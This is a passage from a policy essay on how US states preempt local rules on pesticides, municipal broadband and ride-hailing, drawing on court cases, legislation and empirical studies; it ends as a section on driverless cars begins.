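EPA can restrict a pesticide or cancel its registration, and it must review each registration every 15 years. States can also limit sale and use, and have sometimes done so before EPA. Massachusetts and Wisconsin restricted daminozide, a chemical used on apples, after EPA found it was a carcinogen but before EPA restricted it. Hawaii's legislature voted in 2018 to ban chlorpyrifos, and California's pesticide regulator ended most sales in 2020.

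Hawaii's ban followed a 2016 federal appeals court ruling that state law impliedly preempted Kauai County's pesticide rules. The county had passed the rules in 2013, covering disclosure and buffer zones for large agricultural users. That loss may have led the campaign to turn to the state legislature, where it won a stricter statewide rule. This is only one case, and the campaign in Hawaii was already strong.

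People could also take pesticide makers before a jury. Thousands sued Monsanto, which Bayer now owns, claiming that Roundup had caused their cancers, and the suits put pressure on the company without any new regulation. Monsanto has phased glyphosate out of its Roundup products for home use, which Bayer attributed to the cost of litigation rather than safety concerns.

The Supreme Court closed off most of that route on June 25, 2026. John Durnell of Missouri had used Roundup for about 20 years and developed non-Hodgkin's lymphoma. A jury awarded him $1.25 million because the label carried no cancer warning. The Court reversed, 7 to 2, in *Monsanto Company v. John L. Durnell* (2026).

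Justice Brett Kavanaugh's majority opinion, as Hjelmaas summarizes it, relied on FIFRA's ban on state labeling requirements "in addition to or different from" federal ones. Under an earlier decision, a duty that a state enforces through damages suits counts as a state requirement. EPA's regulations require a manufacturer to use the approved label and not change it without permission, so the majority treated that label as the federal requirement and concluded that a duty to add a cancer warning differed from it. The Court had used similar reasoning to block suits over federally approved medical devices.

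Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch, thought the majority had picked the wrong federal requirement. FIFRA continuously forbids "misbranding", which includes selling a product with inadequate warnings, and it states that registration is no defense to a violation. In her view, EPA's approval is the agency's judgment about whether a label complies, and a jury that finds the label inadequate is enforcing the same standard. The majority considered manufacturers' reporting duties, EPA's monitoring and citizen petitions enough to deal with new evidence. According to IRMI, an insurance research publisher, the dissent warned that companies would have less incentive to ask for label changes as new risks emerged.

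The decision bars only claims that a label lacked a health warning that EPA had assessed and found unnecessary, according to *Supreme Court Reinforces EPA's Primary Role in Pesticide Labeling* (2026), a law firm's summary. That removes the main claim in the Roundup cases. If new evidence persuades people in a state that preempts local pesticide rules that EPA is wrong about a product, their city cannot restrict its use on private land and a jury cannot penalize the manufacturer for omitting the warning, so they have to persuade EPA or their state government.

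### Repeal attempts and the farm bill

Local governments have not regained power over pesticides as they did over smoking. NPMA says that many state legislatures have considered rolling back preemption in recent years, but the industry's latest counts of states with preemption are no lower than the 43 that advocates cite. A narrower proposal failed in New York, where Governor Kathy Hochul twice vetoed a bill to prohibit pesticides in certain local freshwater wetlands. In her second veto message, which NPMA (2024) reprinted for its lobbying, she said the bill would lead to confusion and inconsistent application of state law. Part of the difference may be that smoking campaigners had settled evidence about one product and could often negotiate an end to preemption as part of a statewide ban, while pesticide campaigners must deal with hundreds of products and more disputed evidence.

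The industry has kept asking Congress to preempt local rules in the remaining states. In 2018 the House put such a clause in the farm bill, the food and agriculture law that Congress renews every few years, but negotiators removed it from the final version. The House Agriculture Committee tried again in 2026. According to *Rep. Nancy Mace Files Farm Bill Amendment To Strip Pesticide Loopholes* (2026), from Mace's office, the committee's bill would have ended local authority over the sale, distribution and use of pesticides, and barred states and courts from requiring warnings beyond those the EPA approved. The House Agriculture Committee (2026) defended the labeling clause as protection against an "unworkable patchwork" of state requirements.

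The House removed these clauses on April 30 by 280 votes to 142, according to Bloomberg Government's *Farm Bill Pesticide Language Stripped by House in Amendment Vote* (2026). Two Republicans led the amendment, which had sponsors from both parties. Eight weeks later, the *Durnell* decision gave manufacturers much of the protection from suits over warnings that the House had rejected. In August, Senate Republicans voted down an amendment that would have protected the right to sue, according to SEJ's *Senate Republicans Vote Down Farm Bill Amendment On Pesticide Liability* (2026).

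House and Senate negotiators released a compromise farm bill on December 6, 2026. It omits a clause that would have overturned state animal-welfare laws, SEJ reported in *Congress Forges Compromise To Get Farm Bill Near Finish Line* (2026). A Common Dreams opinion article, *The Farm Bill Deal Is Still a Chemical Industry Wish List* (2026), says the bill would delay EPA's pesticide safety reviews to 2031. Congressional leaders hoped to pass the bill by December 11.

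## Municipal broadband: states that stop cities from building networks

Some American cities own broadband networks and sell high-speed internet service to their residents, as others sell water or electricity. Longmont, Colorado, developed its network, NextLight, after a local vote in 2011. By February 2025, NextLight served more than 28,000 homes and businesses, about two-thirds of the city, according to *Five Year Review*, an analysis for the National League of Cities (Bauer and Herpolsheimer 2025).

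About a third of the states forbid or restrict municipal broadband networks. Unlike smoking and pesticide preemption, which limits cities as regulators, these laws limit them as service providers. Residents lose a possible supplier rather than a legal protection, so any harm would come as slow, expensive or missing service. A city can also do harm by building a network that fails and leaves taxpayers to cover the debt.

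### What the laws forbid

*The State of State Preemption* (Gonsalves, 2024) describes 16 states' laws, which range from near-total bans to conditions that a determined city could meet. Gonsalves wrote it for the Institute for Local Self-Reliance, which campaigns for municipal networks.

| Type of limit | Example |
|---|---|
| Ban | Nebraska bars every public body except public power suppliers from selling broadband, retail or wholesale. |
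| Ban by population | Nevada bars cities of 25,000 or more people and counties of 55,000 or more from selling telecommunications service. |
| Referendum | Louisiana requires a local vote first. |
| Territory | Tennessee lets a city's electric utility sell internet service only where it sells power. |
| Private companies first | In Pennsylvania, a city must ask the local phone company for service, and may build only if the company does not agree within two months. |
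| Pricing | Virginia requires municipal rates in line with private companies' costs. |
| Financing | Alabama forbids cities to pay a network's start-up costs from local taxes. |
| Wholesale only | Utah lets most cities build a network but not sell service on it directly to residents. |

The pricing rules usually require a city to "impute" costs, or add to its prices the taxes and other expenses that a private company would pay. As a result, a city that can provide service more cheaply cannot pass the savings on to customers.

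Some states combine several limits. North Carolina's 2011 law restricts where cities can offer service, requires them to account for imputed costs, bans subsidies from other city services, and requires public hearings and a special election. Federal regulators estimated that the law's procedural steps alone could take about 27 months.

### Why federal regulators could not lift the limits

In 1997 Missouri barred its cities from selling telecommunications service. Cities and city-owned utilities asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to override the ban under Section 253 of the Telecommunications Act of 1996, which says that no state or local law may prohibit "any entity" from providing such service. The FCC refused because it did not consider a city an "entity" separate from its state. A federal appeals court disagreed, but the Supreme Court sided with Missouri, 8 to 1, in *Nixon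 v. Missouri Municipal League* (2004). Davis Wright Tremaine's *U.S. Supreme Court Rules That Section 253 of the Communications Act* (2004) summarizes the decision.

The Court gave two reasons. First, a city's powers come from its state, so lifting a state ban would not give the city any power to act ("freedom is not authority"). Only cities in states with older grants of power could then have built networks. Second, Congress must speak clearly before a federal agency may come between a state and its cities, and "any entity" could easily mean only private companies. Justice John Paul Stevens dissented, arguing that Congress knew about publicly owned utilities and meant to include them. A similar requirement of clear language had protected a town's pesticide ordinance in *Mortier*, but in *Nixon* it protected a state's power to restrict its towns.

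A second dispute began with two networks already in operation. Chattanooga's Electric Power Board (EPB), which the city owns, sells power across 600 square miles of Tennessee and Georgia. It opened its fiber-optic network to homes in 2009. In 2010 it became the first provider in the country to offer every customer a gigabit per second, 40 times the speed the FCC later set as the minimum for broadband. About 63,000 of its 170,000 electric customers subscribed. Comcast, which had been raising its rates sharply for years, stopped and then lowered them, and both Comcast and AT&T began to offer much faster downloads. People just outside EPB's territory repeatedly asked for the service, but a 1999 state law prevented EPB from selling it to them.

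Wilson, North Carolina, ran fiber between its own buildings in 2005, and residents and businesses asked to connect. The city council voted unanimously in 2006 to build a public network called Greenlight, which offered gigabit service to homes by 2013. Time Warner held its rates steady in Wilson while raising them in places without that competition. The 2011 state law exempted existing networks, but Wilson would lose its exemption if it expanded past the city limits. The city already sold electricity in five other counties, where people were asking for Greenlight.

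EPB and Wilson petitioned the FCC, which overrode most of the limits in 2015. It relied on Section 706 of the 1996 act, which directs it to remove "barriers to infrastructure investment". To distinguish *Nixon*, the FCC argued that Missouri had decided whether its cities could enter the business, while Tennessee and North Carolina had let cities in and then regulated how they competed. The FCC considered that kind of regulation to be communications policy, which is a federal subject.

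The Sixth Circuit reversed the order in *State of North Carolina v. FCC* (2016), better known as *Tennessee v. FCC*. No federal rule governed how large an area providers served, so the FCC was only deciding whether the state or the city would make that choice. The judges held that under *Nixon* an agency needs a clear statement from Congress to do that, and Section 706 does not mention cities. They also found it odd that, under the FCC's distinction, a state could ban municipal networks completely but could not allow them with limits.

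Judge Helene White agreed about most of the provisions but would have let the FCC override North Carolina's rule on imputed costs, because she thought it regulated prices and had little to do with how the state organizes its government. The majority said it did not question the public benefits of expanding these networks. The Tennessee Attorney General (2016) likewise said the case "was not about access to broadband" but about federal power over the state.

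After these rulings, a city whose state forbids a network has to persuade its legislature or get Congress to write an explicit override, and the Sixth Circuit left open whether even Congress could do that. The FCC has more room to act when cities regulate broadband, since Section 253 explicitly covers local rules as well as state ones. In 2026 it proposed to override local rules on building broadband lines, arguing that too many local governments cause excessive delay, according to *Cities Across US Oppose Trump FCC Plan to Preempt Local Broadband Rules* (2026), Slashdot's summary of an Ars Technica report.

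### What the limits did to coverage

The best evidence on coverage comes from *State broadband policy* (Whitacre and Gallardo, 2020), which tracked about 3,140 counties from 2012 to 2018. It was the only study on municipal restrictions that the Southern Rural Development Center (2023) listed in its summary of recent research on state broadband policy.

Whitacre and Gallardo measured the share of each county's residents who could get a fixed, non-satellite connection with speeds of 25 megabits per second for downloads and 3 for uploads. The county average rose from 32 percent to 79 percent over the period. They identified which states restricted networks owned by cities or cooperatives by combining a Pew Charitable Trusts database of state laws with answers from officials in 31 states.

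A simple comparison of states could mislead in two ways. A county's coverage this year depends heavily on its coverage last year, and states with poor coverage may be more likely to pass broadband laws in the first place. Whitacre and Gallardo used a method called system GMM (generalized method of moments) to deal with both. It includes last year's coverage in the equation, and it predicts each state's policies from earlier data and from the state's political leanings, so that the estimate does not simply pick up states reacting to their own coverage. The equation for overall coverage, leaving out terms for income, education, density and other county traits, is:

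coverage this year = 0.433 × coverage last year − 0.031 × restriction last year

"Restriction" is 1 if the state limits municipal or cooperative networks and 0 otherwise. The second coefficient means a restriction lowered coverage by 3.1 percentage points. Estimates for other outcomes were similar or smaller.

| Share of residents with access to | All areas | Rural areas |
|---|---|---|
| Broadband at 25/3 speeds | 3.1 points lower | 3.7 points lower |
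| Fiber | 2.2 points lower | 1.6 points lower |
| Two or more providers at 25/3 speeds | 1.8 points lower | No significant difference |

Whitacre and Gallardo describe the effects as relatively small. Part of each year's shortfall carries over to the next, so the equation implies that a restriction in force for many years would widen the gap to about 5.5 points (0.031 divided by 1 − 0.433). That is still modest next to the 47-point rise in average coverage over the same period.

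There are reasons to doubt even a small effect. Before adjustment, 25/3 coverage grew at similar rates with and without restrictions, and counties in restrictive states had more competition. When Whitacre and Gallardo ran the model on 50 states instead of 3,140 counties, no policy had a significant effect. That version had far less data and failed a validity test, so it does not refute the main result. But legislatures make these laws for whole states, and the share of states with restrictions fell only from 44 to 40 percent, so the county results depend on few policy changes. The method also assumes that a state's politics affect coverage only through the policies in the model, which is hard to verify.

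The measurements are rough as well. The FCC counted a whole census block as served if one home in it could get service, which may have overstated coverage by as much as 20 percent. The yes-or-no variable for state restrictions treats Nebraska's ban the same as Florida's requirement for hearings and financial plans. An earlier study, Wallsten (2005), concluded that most state broadband policies, including limits on municipal networks, did little to increase the share of people with broadband.

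The average effect across all counties would probably be small even if the laws mattered a lot in some places, because most cities would not build a network anyway. That average also leaves out price. BroadbandNow's *Municipal Broadband Is Roadblocked Or Outlawed In 22 States* (2020) found that residents of states without restrictions had better access to plans costing $60 a month or less, but it compared simple averages, which don't account for the many other differences between states. The rate changes in Chattanooga and Wilson are more direct evidence on price, though they come from only two cities, both with successful networks.

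### Networks that lost money

Supporters of the restrictions have argued that government should not compete with private companies (Campus Technology, *Laws Prohibit or Restrict Municipal Broadband Networks in 20-Plus States*, 2016) and that taxpayers will end up paying for failed networks. The second argument has some support. Yoo and Pfenninger of the University of Pennsylvania, cited by Whitacre and Gallardo, examined 20 municipal fiber projects that reported their broadband finances separately for 2010 to 2014. Eleven spent more cash than they took in, and only two were on course to recover their costs within the expected life of the network. Provo, Utah, sold its network to Google for one dollar in 2013, and residents kept paying off the bonds.

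Five years is a short window for judging a fiber network, which costs the most at the start and gains customers slowly. Revenue from EPB's network contributed to a higher credit rating for the utility in 2012, and Wilson reported positive cash flow. The FCC rejected opponents' claim that municipal networks fail at a high rate, and added that the law did not require it to find any particular network certain to succeed.

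The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, still argues that most local governments have "neither the competence nor the economies of scale" to match private providers. The Institute for Local Self-Reliance's *state preemption* page calls the foundation industry-backed and says its study generalized from very few networks. Neither organization is neutral. Cash flow also leaves out what residents save when a private rival cuts its prices, and those savings can make a network worthwhile even if it runs a loss. But residents who never subscribe still share the risk of the network's debt.

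Some restrictions address the concern about losses better than others. A feasibility study or a local vote makes a city consider the cost before it borrows. A territorial limit keeps a successful utility from spreading its fixed costs over more customers, although it also protects local ratepayers from paying for an expansion that mainly benefits other towns. Nevada's law bars the larger cities, which could spread costs most widely, and leaves small towns free to build. That makes little sense as protection against losses, though private companies may be least willing to invest in small towns.

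### Four states change course

The Institute for Local Self-Reliance's *Preemption Detente* counted 19 states with barriers to municipal broadband before the recent repeals. Arkansas had barred most cities without their own electric utility from selling internet service, but it loosened its law in 2021 with a bill that passed unanimously (Casper 2021, *Pandemic Possible Inflection Point in States' Move Away from Restrictions*). Washington State also removed barriers that year. In May 2023, Colorado repealed a 2005 law that had required a local vote (Institute for Local Self-Reliance, *Colorado Repeal Of Community Broadband Ban A Turning Point*). A year later, Minnesota dropped its requirement that 65 percent of local voters approve a municipal telecommunications network.

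These repeals went against the general trend. Bauer and Herpolsheimer tracked more than ten subjects from 2019 to 2024, and municipal broadband and elections were the only two in which fewer states preempted local governments in 2024 than in 2019. The average state preempted three of the subjects in 2019 and four in 2024.

The best available figure for 2026 is still the 16 states on Gonsalves's list, updated in October 2024. Subtracting four states from 19 would leave 15, but totals vary because trackers disagree about which restrictions are significant, according to the Benton Institute's *Another US state repeals law that protected ISPs from municipal competition*. BroadbandNow's *Defining Municipal Broadband Roadblocks* (2019) explained why it counted 25 states when another tracker counted 19.

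Gonsalves credits the pandemic with persuading all four states. Work, school and government services moved online in 2020, and legislators heard from people who could not take part. In 2021 Congress created the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) program, with about $42 billion for new networks, and told states to ensure that cities and cooperatives could participate. The program's rule, quoted in BroadbandNow's *Municipal Broadband 2022* (2022), required each state to say whether it would waive its limits on public providers and, if not, how it would apply them. Broadband Breakfast's *Minnesota Clears Path for Community-Owned Broadband* (2024) links Minnesota's repeal to the coming grants.

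The grants were a weak incentive, because states that kept their restrictions still received their shares. South Carolina acknowledged in its plan for the money that its law was an obstacle to universal service, but the legislature left the law in place. The pandemic and the grants also reached all 19 states, so they cannot explain why only a few changed their laws. In Colorado, the form of the law was probably part of the reason. Any community could opt out of the ban by local vote, and more than 120 did. By 2023, Longmont, Loveland, Fort Collins and Estes Park had working networks, and many Colorado voters had already rejected the restriction. Arkansas had no comparable series of local votes, so this does not explain every repeal.

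### A protected market and missing comparisons

Legislators in several states restricted municipal broadband after they had seen a city network. North Carolina passed its restrictions five years after Wilson voted to build Greenlight, and Louisiana tightened its law after Lafayette launched a network. These legislatures already knew that cities could build networks when they chose to limit the competition. Gonsalves says that cable and phone lobbyists wrote many of the statutes. Some legislators may also have sincerely thought it unfair for a government to compete with companies that it taxes and regulates.

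The laws mostly made the existing market structure harder to change. Where a state keeps a city out, residents depend on private companies, cooperatives and whatever providers state or federal subsidies attract. Coverage still grew quickly in states with restrictions. But a company that has faced no public rival for fifteen years has had time to sign up most of the customers a new city network would need to cover its costs, so repeal does not put a city back where it was before the ban.

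The laws also removed a source of evidence. The FCC could see how Time Warner responded to a public competitor because Wilson had built one. Gonsalves reports that no new municipal network has opened in North Carolina since the 2011 law, so nobody can observe how new networks would have affected private companies' prices in other cities, or how many of those networks would have failed. The legislature thus lost the best way to find out whether its concern about failure was justified.

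## Ride-hailing: Austin and the state laws that overrode cities

The ride-hailing companies that wanted states' help were newcomers, unlike the established cable and phone companies that had asked states to keep cities out of the broadband market. Uber and Lyft, whose smartphone apps match passengers with drivers who use their own cars, entered a business that most American cities already regulated, commonly by limiting the number of taxis, fixing fares and licensing drivers. Between 2013 and early 2018, most state legislatures took away some or all of the cities' power over the new services.

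### Austin, 2014 to 2017

Uber and Lyft were already carrying passengers in Austin, Texas, when the city council legalized their services by a vote of 6 to 1 in October 2014, according to CultureMap Austin's *Ride on, Austin*. The interim ordinance required $1 million in commercial liability insurance and let the companies run their own background checks on drivers.

Those checks became the main dispute when the council turned to permanent rules. The companies relied on commercial databases of criminal records. Austin required taxi drivers to give fingerprints, which help confirm an applicant's identity and allow a search of FBI records. The Daily Texan (2015) reported that an official of SafePlace, a local group that helps victims of violence, told the council in October 2015 that recent reports linked four ride-hailing drivers to sexual harassment or assault. Houston already required fingerprints,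 and its mayor wrote to Austin that in ten months the city had found criminal histories in several applicants who had passed a commercial check.

The companies answered that many of their drivers work fewer than 20 hours a week and would not bother to visit a fingerprinting office. Their supporters added that fingerprint records can include arrests on charges that prosecutors later dropped. Austin's police chief favored broader checks but worried more about losing late-night rides, because he thought many sexual assaults happened when vulnerable people could not get home from downtown. In December the council voted 9 to 2 to require fingerprinting, phased in over a year, according to The Texas Tribune (2015).

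Lyft's spokeswoman said the company did not operate anywhere that required fingerprints. Uber did, in Houston. Supporters of the companies collected more than 25,000 certified signatures for a weaker ordinance, which forced the council either to adopt it or to hold an election. On May 7, 2016, voters rejected that ordinance, Proposition 1, by 48,673 to 38,539 (The Texas Tribune, 2016). About 17 percent of eligible voters took part. The companies had spent $8.7 million, more than $200 for each vote they won, while their opponents had spent $132,000, according to Quartz's *Uber and Lyft have finally lost a game of political hardball*. Both companies suspended service in Austin two days after the vote.

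For the year that Uber and Lyft were gone, smaller services, including a nonprofit called RideAustin, operated under the city's rules, including the fingerprint requirement. RideAustin's founders said they paid drivers more than Uber and Lyft had. But its app and that of another replacement, Fasten, crashed in March 2017 during South by Southwest, the city's biggest festival, according to Axios' *What Minneapolis can learn from Uber and Lyft's year-long exit in Austin* (2024).

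The state overrode the cities' rules with House Bill 100, which passed the House 110 to 35 and the Senate 21 to 9. Governor Greg Abbott signed it on May 29, 2017, and Uber and Lyft returned to Austin the same day. A Texas law takes effect immediately only if two-thirds of all the members of each chamber vote for it. The bill got exactly the 21 votes it needed in the 31-member Senate. With one fewer, the cities' rules would have lasted until September.

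The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 100* makes the regulation of ride-hailing "an exclusive power and function of this state." It voids existing local ordinances and forbids cities to tax the companies, license them, set their rates or impose any other requirement. Airports and cruise-ship terminals may still set some rules, and ordinary traffic laws apply. The ban on local rules has no sunset clause. In the same session, the legislature barred local rules on driverless cars.

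HB 100 replaced some local rules with state ones. Companies must have a state permit, run a commercial criminal check on each driver every year, and show passengers the rates before a ride. *Uber State Interference* (Borkholder, Montgomery and colleagues, 2018) compares the state's requirements with those of the cities.

| Requirement | Austin | Houston | HB 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprint check | Yes | Yes | No |
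| City driver permit | Yes | Yes | No |
| Vehicle standards beyond state inspection | Yes | Yes | No |
| Limit on drivers' hours | 12 in 24 | 12 in 24 | None |
| Limit on surge pricing | Yes | No | None |

The state law sets background check requirements that cities cannot exceed. It does not limit drivers' hours or surge pricing, which raises fares when demand is high, and it bars cities from doing so.

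Abbott said the law would end a "patchwork" of local rules, and the Texas Legislature's analysis of the bill called many of those rules arbitrary. The Texas A&M Transportation Institute's *State vs. Local Control at the Center of Legislative Debates* (2017) put the number of affected cities at 20 and gave arguments on both sides. A driver who wanted to pick up passengers in both San Antonio and Austin would have faced two sets of rules. Local taxi regulation has also been most useful where people hail cabs on the street, because they cannot easily compare prices there, whereas ride-hailing apps work by dispatch. But ride-hailing companies were already complying with local rules in dozens of Texas cities, and it was not clear that such rules had slowed the industry's growth nationally.

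### How most states came to preempt

Borkholder and colleagues, writing for the National Employment Law Project, a workers' rights group, counted 41 states whose laws removed some or all local power over ride-hailing. Racabi, a labor-law scholar at Cornell, later put the total at 42. Borkholder and colleagues also counted 43 states that preempted substantially all local gun rules, but the gun lobby had taken far longer to win those laws.

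Mobility Lab, a transportation research group, found in August 2017 that 33 states explicitly preempted local rules and seven did so in part, but these laws differed considerably. Illinois set only minimum standards, and New York exempted its largest cities. According to Racabi, a few states let a city ban ride-hailing but not regulate it in any other way, so a council there that wants only to require fingerprint checks cannot do so.

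Most of these laws drew on a model bill that Uber and Lyft drafted in December 2014 with the American Legislative Exchange Council, which also distributes model bills on pesticides. Wen (2024), in *Informational lobbying, information asymmetry, and the adoption of the ride-hailing model policy*, compared the bill with 86 laws that 49 states had passed by 2019. The average similarity was 0.68 on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means identical.

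Wen also examined when lobbying made laws more similar to the model. In legislatures that held no public hearing on ride-hailing, going from an average to an unusually high number of company lobbyists was associated with a 294 percent increase in similarity, compared with 9 percent in legislatures that held one. Local news coverage and a more professional legislature also weakened the effect of lobbying. The percentages somewhat overstate the contrast, because a score that cannot exceed 1 can rise that much only from a very low starting point. Legislatures already skeptical of the companies may also have been more likely to hold hearings. Still, the finding on professional legislatures is consistent with Shipan and Volden's on smoking laws.

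Borkholder and colleagues read emails between legislators and lobbyists to see how the state bills were drafted. Uber wrote or co-wrote the first drafts in Oregon and Ohio, although Oregon's bill failed. In Florida, a senator's staff sent Uber the first version of a bill and called it "our Uber language." Uber had 370 lobbyists in 44 states in 2016, and reported spending between $820,000 and $1.6 million in Texas in the first half of 2017, when HB 100 passed. Their report is advocacy, but these details come from official emails and lobbying disclosures that anyone can check.

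The timing of the laws also suggests that the companies were behind them. *Who Governs What?* (Rosebrook 2019), an analysis of state and local rules through 2018, found that cities regulated soon after the services arrived, including cities that welcomed them. States preempted local rules when the companies lobbied, particularly in the year after a city had restricted ride-hailing, rather than in response to the services' arrival. Tobacco companies had followed a similar pattern two decades earlier.

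Lobbying only partly explains how Uber and Lyft beat an established taxi industry with allies in city halls. Collier, Dubal and Carter (2018), in *Disrupting Regulation, Regulating Disruption*, use the term "challenger capture" for the result when a new company ignores existing rules until it has a large base of customers, and legislators then write it a separate, lighter set of rules while its competitors remain under the old ones. Riders and drivers are too scattered to organize themselves, so Uber organized them through its app. In January 2016 it emailed every rider in the Miami area a one-click link for writing to their county commissioner, under the subject line "Save Uber in Miami-Dade." The commission's chairman withdrew a proposal to hold taxis and ride-hailing to similar rules.

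Riders who answered such messages did want the service, but the messages were about whether Uber should stay, and the commission was deciding what rules it should follow. Austin is unusual because voters there voted on the narrower question of fingerprint checks for drivers and sided with the city, after a campaign that the companies dominated.

State legislatures could also declare that drivers were not employees, which no city could do. Employee status, which brings a right to a minimum wage and unemployment insurance, depends mostly on state and federal law. By 2018, laws in 25 states presumed or declared that ride-hailing drivers were not employees. *Labor Platforms and Gig Work* (Collier, Dubal and Carter 2017) concluded that Uber fought hardest against rules that gave drivers employment rights and rules that slowed recruitment. Nearly half of its drivers quit within a year, so it always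 needed new ones. This helps explain why it would spend millions to avoid a fingerprinting requirement for drivers.

### What legislators knew and what came later

New York's mayor proposed a cap on ride-hailing vehicles in 2015, partly because of traffic, and then dropped it. Few cities had measured ride-hailing's effect on traffic at that point. When cities began to respond to the extra traffic, the companies had already won laws in more than 40 states, according to The Information.

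The best-known measurement of ride-hailing's effect on traffic came from San Francisco. Erhardt and colleagues, in *Do transportation network companies decrease or increase congestion?* (2019), did not have the companies' trip records, so they used data that other researchers had collected by repeatedly querying the apps for nearby cars. They used the city's travel model to simulate 2016 without ride-hailing. Weekday traffic delay rose 62 percent between 2010 and 2016, compared with 22 percent in the simulation. Attributing the difference to ride-hailing assumes that the model correctly estimated how much traffic new jobs and residents would have added anyway.

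Uber and Lyft left Austin all at once for reasons unrelated to traffic, which let the economist Matt Tarduno compare traffic speeds before and after their departure. In a study he discussed with Streetsblog LA (2021), he estimated that the two companies had slowed daytime traffic by about 2.3 percent. He put the cost of the slowdown at $33 million to $52 million a year, about as much as the service was worth to its riders. Replacement apps were running for most of the time the two companies were gone, so his figure may understate the effect of ride-hailing as a whole. The estimated slowdown is still much smaller than San Francisco's, which suggests that a single statewide rule would suit some cities badly.

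In *Measuring the Impact of an Unanticipated Suspension of Ride-Sourcing in Austin, Texas*, Hampshire, Simek and colleagues (2018) surveyed people who had used the services before the suspension. About 9 percent said they had bought an additional vehicle because of it. Switching to a personal car may also have been associated with more trips, according to the University of Michigan, where some of the work was done, though the sample did not represent the whole city.

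**Traffic deaths.** Uber was telling officials by 2015 that its service reduced drunk driving. Independent studies have disagreed about deaths, largely because they measured ride-hailing differently:

- Brazil and Kirk (2016) compared large metropolitan counties before and after Uber arrived and found no change in traffic deaths.
- Barrios, Hochberg and Yi, in *The Cost of Convenience*, used the staggered dates on which the services reached American cities and found about 3 percent more deaths afterward, which they attributed partly to more driving.
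- Anderson and Davis, in *Uber and Traffic Fatalities*, obtained Uber's own monthly figures for each neighborhood and found about 4 percent fewer deaths overall and 6 percent fewer involving alcohol.

Anderson and Davis have the better measure, because a launch date shows only that the service was available, and ridership varied enormously within and between cities after launch. When they used launch dates alone, their estimates became inconsistent and statistically insignificant. The effect they found was concentrated on nights and weekends, when more people drink. In Travis County, which includes Austin, more ride-hailing trips were also associated with slightly fewer crashes and drunk-driving offenses, but not with fewer deaths. On present evidence, legislators who welcomed ride-hailing as a safety measure were probably right that it reduces drunk driving.

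When Texas passed HB 100, the public evidence on sexual assault in ride-hailing consisted of individual cases like those the SafePlace official had described. Uber published its first national count in December 2019, after nearly all the state laws had passed. It listed 5,981 reports of serious sexual assault in 2017 and 2018, over about 2.3 billion trips. In 2021, Lyft published a count of 4,158 reports for 2017 to 2019.

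In August 2025 the New York Times reported, citing court records, that Uber had received reports of sexual assault or misconduct on 400,181 trips in the United States between 2017 and 2022. Uber had disclosed 12,522 serious assaults for those years. The company said that about three-quarters of the 400,181 were less serious incidents, such as comments on a passenger's appearance, and that it had provided 6.3 billion trips. By those figures, riders or drivers reported sexual assault or misconduct on about one trip in 16,000 and a serious assault on about one in 500,000.

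These numbers do not show that fingerprints would have helped, since no background check can flag an attacker who has no record. Houston's evidence showed only that fingerprints found some records that commercial checks had missed. Austin and Houston could have compared assault reports from before and after their rules, but HB 100 voided both ordinances. Passengers can still sue, and thousands have sued Uber.

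Legislators had plenty of warning about driver pay. Uber cut fares by 20 percent in many cities in the fall of 2014, and drivers protested. In January 2017 it agreed to pay $20 million to settle federal charges that it had exaggerated what drivers could earn. HB 100, passed four months later, treats drivers as independent contractors if they can choose their hours and work for competitors. Borkholder and colleagues could not find any public hearing on the 2017 bills in Texas or Florida at which legislators or the companies raised the subject. Many drivers value the flexibility and drive only a few hours a week, but full-time drivers also lose employee protections, and HB 100 bars their city from setting a pay standard for them.

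### New York City and Minnesota

New York City kept its authority over ride-hailing and used it after the evidence of crowding and low pay had built up. In August 2018 the city council froze new licenses for most ride-hailing vehicles and authorized a minimum rate of pay. The economists James Parrott and Michael Reich helped design the rate using trip records that the city required companies to hand over. They estimated that 85 percent of drivers earned less than the target of $17.22 an hour after expenses. The formula that took effect in February 2019 was:

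minimum pay for a trip = (0.631 × miles + 0.287 × minutes) ÷ utilization rate

The utilization rate is the share of a driver's working time spent with a passenger in the car, initially set at 0.58. Dividing trip pay by this rate compensates drivers for time spent waiting and discourages companies from putting more cars on the road than they can fill. Drivers earned at least $23 for a trip of 7.5 miles and 30 minutes.

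New York's rules hurt some drivers. Lyft and Uber began locking drivers out of their apps at slow times to keep utilization up, and new drivers who could not license a car of their own had to rent one. The companies also had strong financial reasons to stay in New York, so a smaller city may not be able to infer much about its own bargaining power from New York's experience.

In 2024 the Minneapolis council overrode the mayor's veto and set minimum pay for ride-hailing drivers at $1.40 a mile and 51 cents a minute. Uber and Lyft said they would leave, and the council postponed the start date while the legislature looked for a compromise. In May the state set its own minimum of $1.28 a mile and 31 cents a minute and barred cities from setting theirs, and the companies stayed. For a 7.5-mile, 30-minute trip, the city's minimum would have been $25.80, while the state's is $18.90.

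Minnesota's law, like HB 100, stops cities from setting stricter rules, but it also guarantees drivers minimum pay, which they did not have before. California made a similar trade in 2020, when voters approved Proposition 22. It guarantees app-based drivers certain minimum earnings, classifies them as contractors and restricts local regulation, according to Ballotpedia's *Ridesharing preemption conflicts between state and local governments*. The Minneapolis ordinance probably forced Minnesota's legislature to act. The governor had vetoed a statewide pay bill the year before, and legislators agreed on a pay rate only after the companies had set a date to leave.

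### Who has the trip records

HB 100 requires a company to keep a record of every ride for at least five years. A city may see those records only if the company agrees to share them. Any public body that receives them must withhold them from public-records requests and may not give them to a third party without a court order or subpoena.

Texas cities therefore cannot tell how many of the cars on a street are working for Uber or how long those cars drive empty between passengers. They need that information to decide where to put pickup zones and to judge whether their buses are losing riders to the apps. They would also need it to persuade the legislature to restore their power. Illinois law sets only minimum standards, and Chicago requires the companies to report their trips and has published the data since 2019. New York City also publishes trip records.

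Researchers have partly worked around the gap by querying the apps in San Francisco and studying the companies' departure from Austin, where the nonprofit RideAustin released its own trip data. But these opportunities come by chance, and the study with the best measure of ride-hailing's effect on traffic deaths relied on figures that Uber chose to provide.

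## Driverless cars: local rules barred before the cars arrived

Texas barred local rules on driverless cars in 2017, in the same session in which it overrode Austin's ride-hailing ordinance. Uber and Lyft had already operated in Austin, so both sides of the ride-hailing dispute could argue from local experience. Driverless taxis came later. Planning Magazine's *As Robotaxis Arrive, Cities Face a New Transportation Challenge* describes how, by the summer of 2025, a visitor who ordered an Uber in Austin could get a car without a driver. Driverless cars are the only AI technology with a record of several years under state preemption.

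### When states acted

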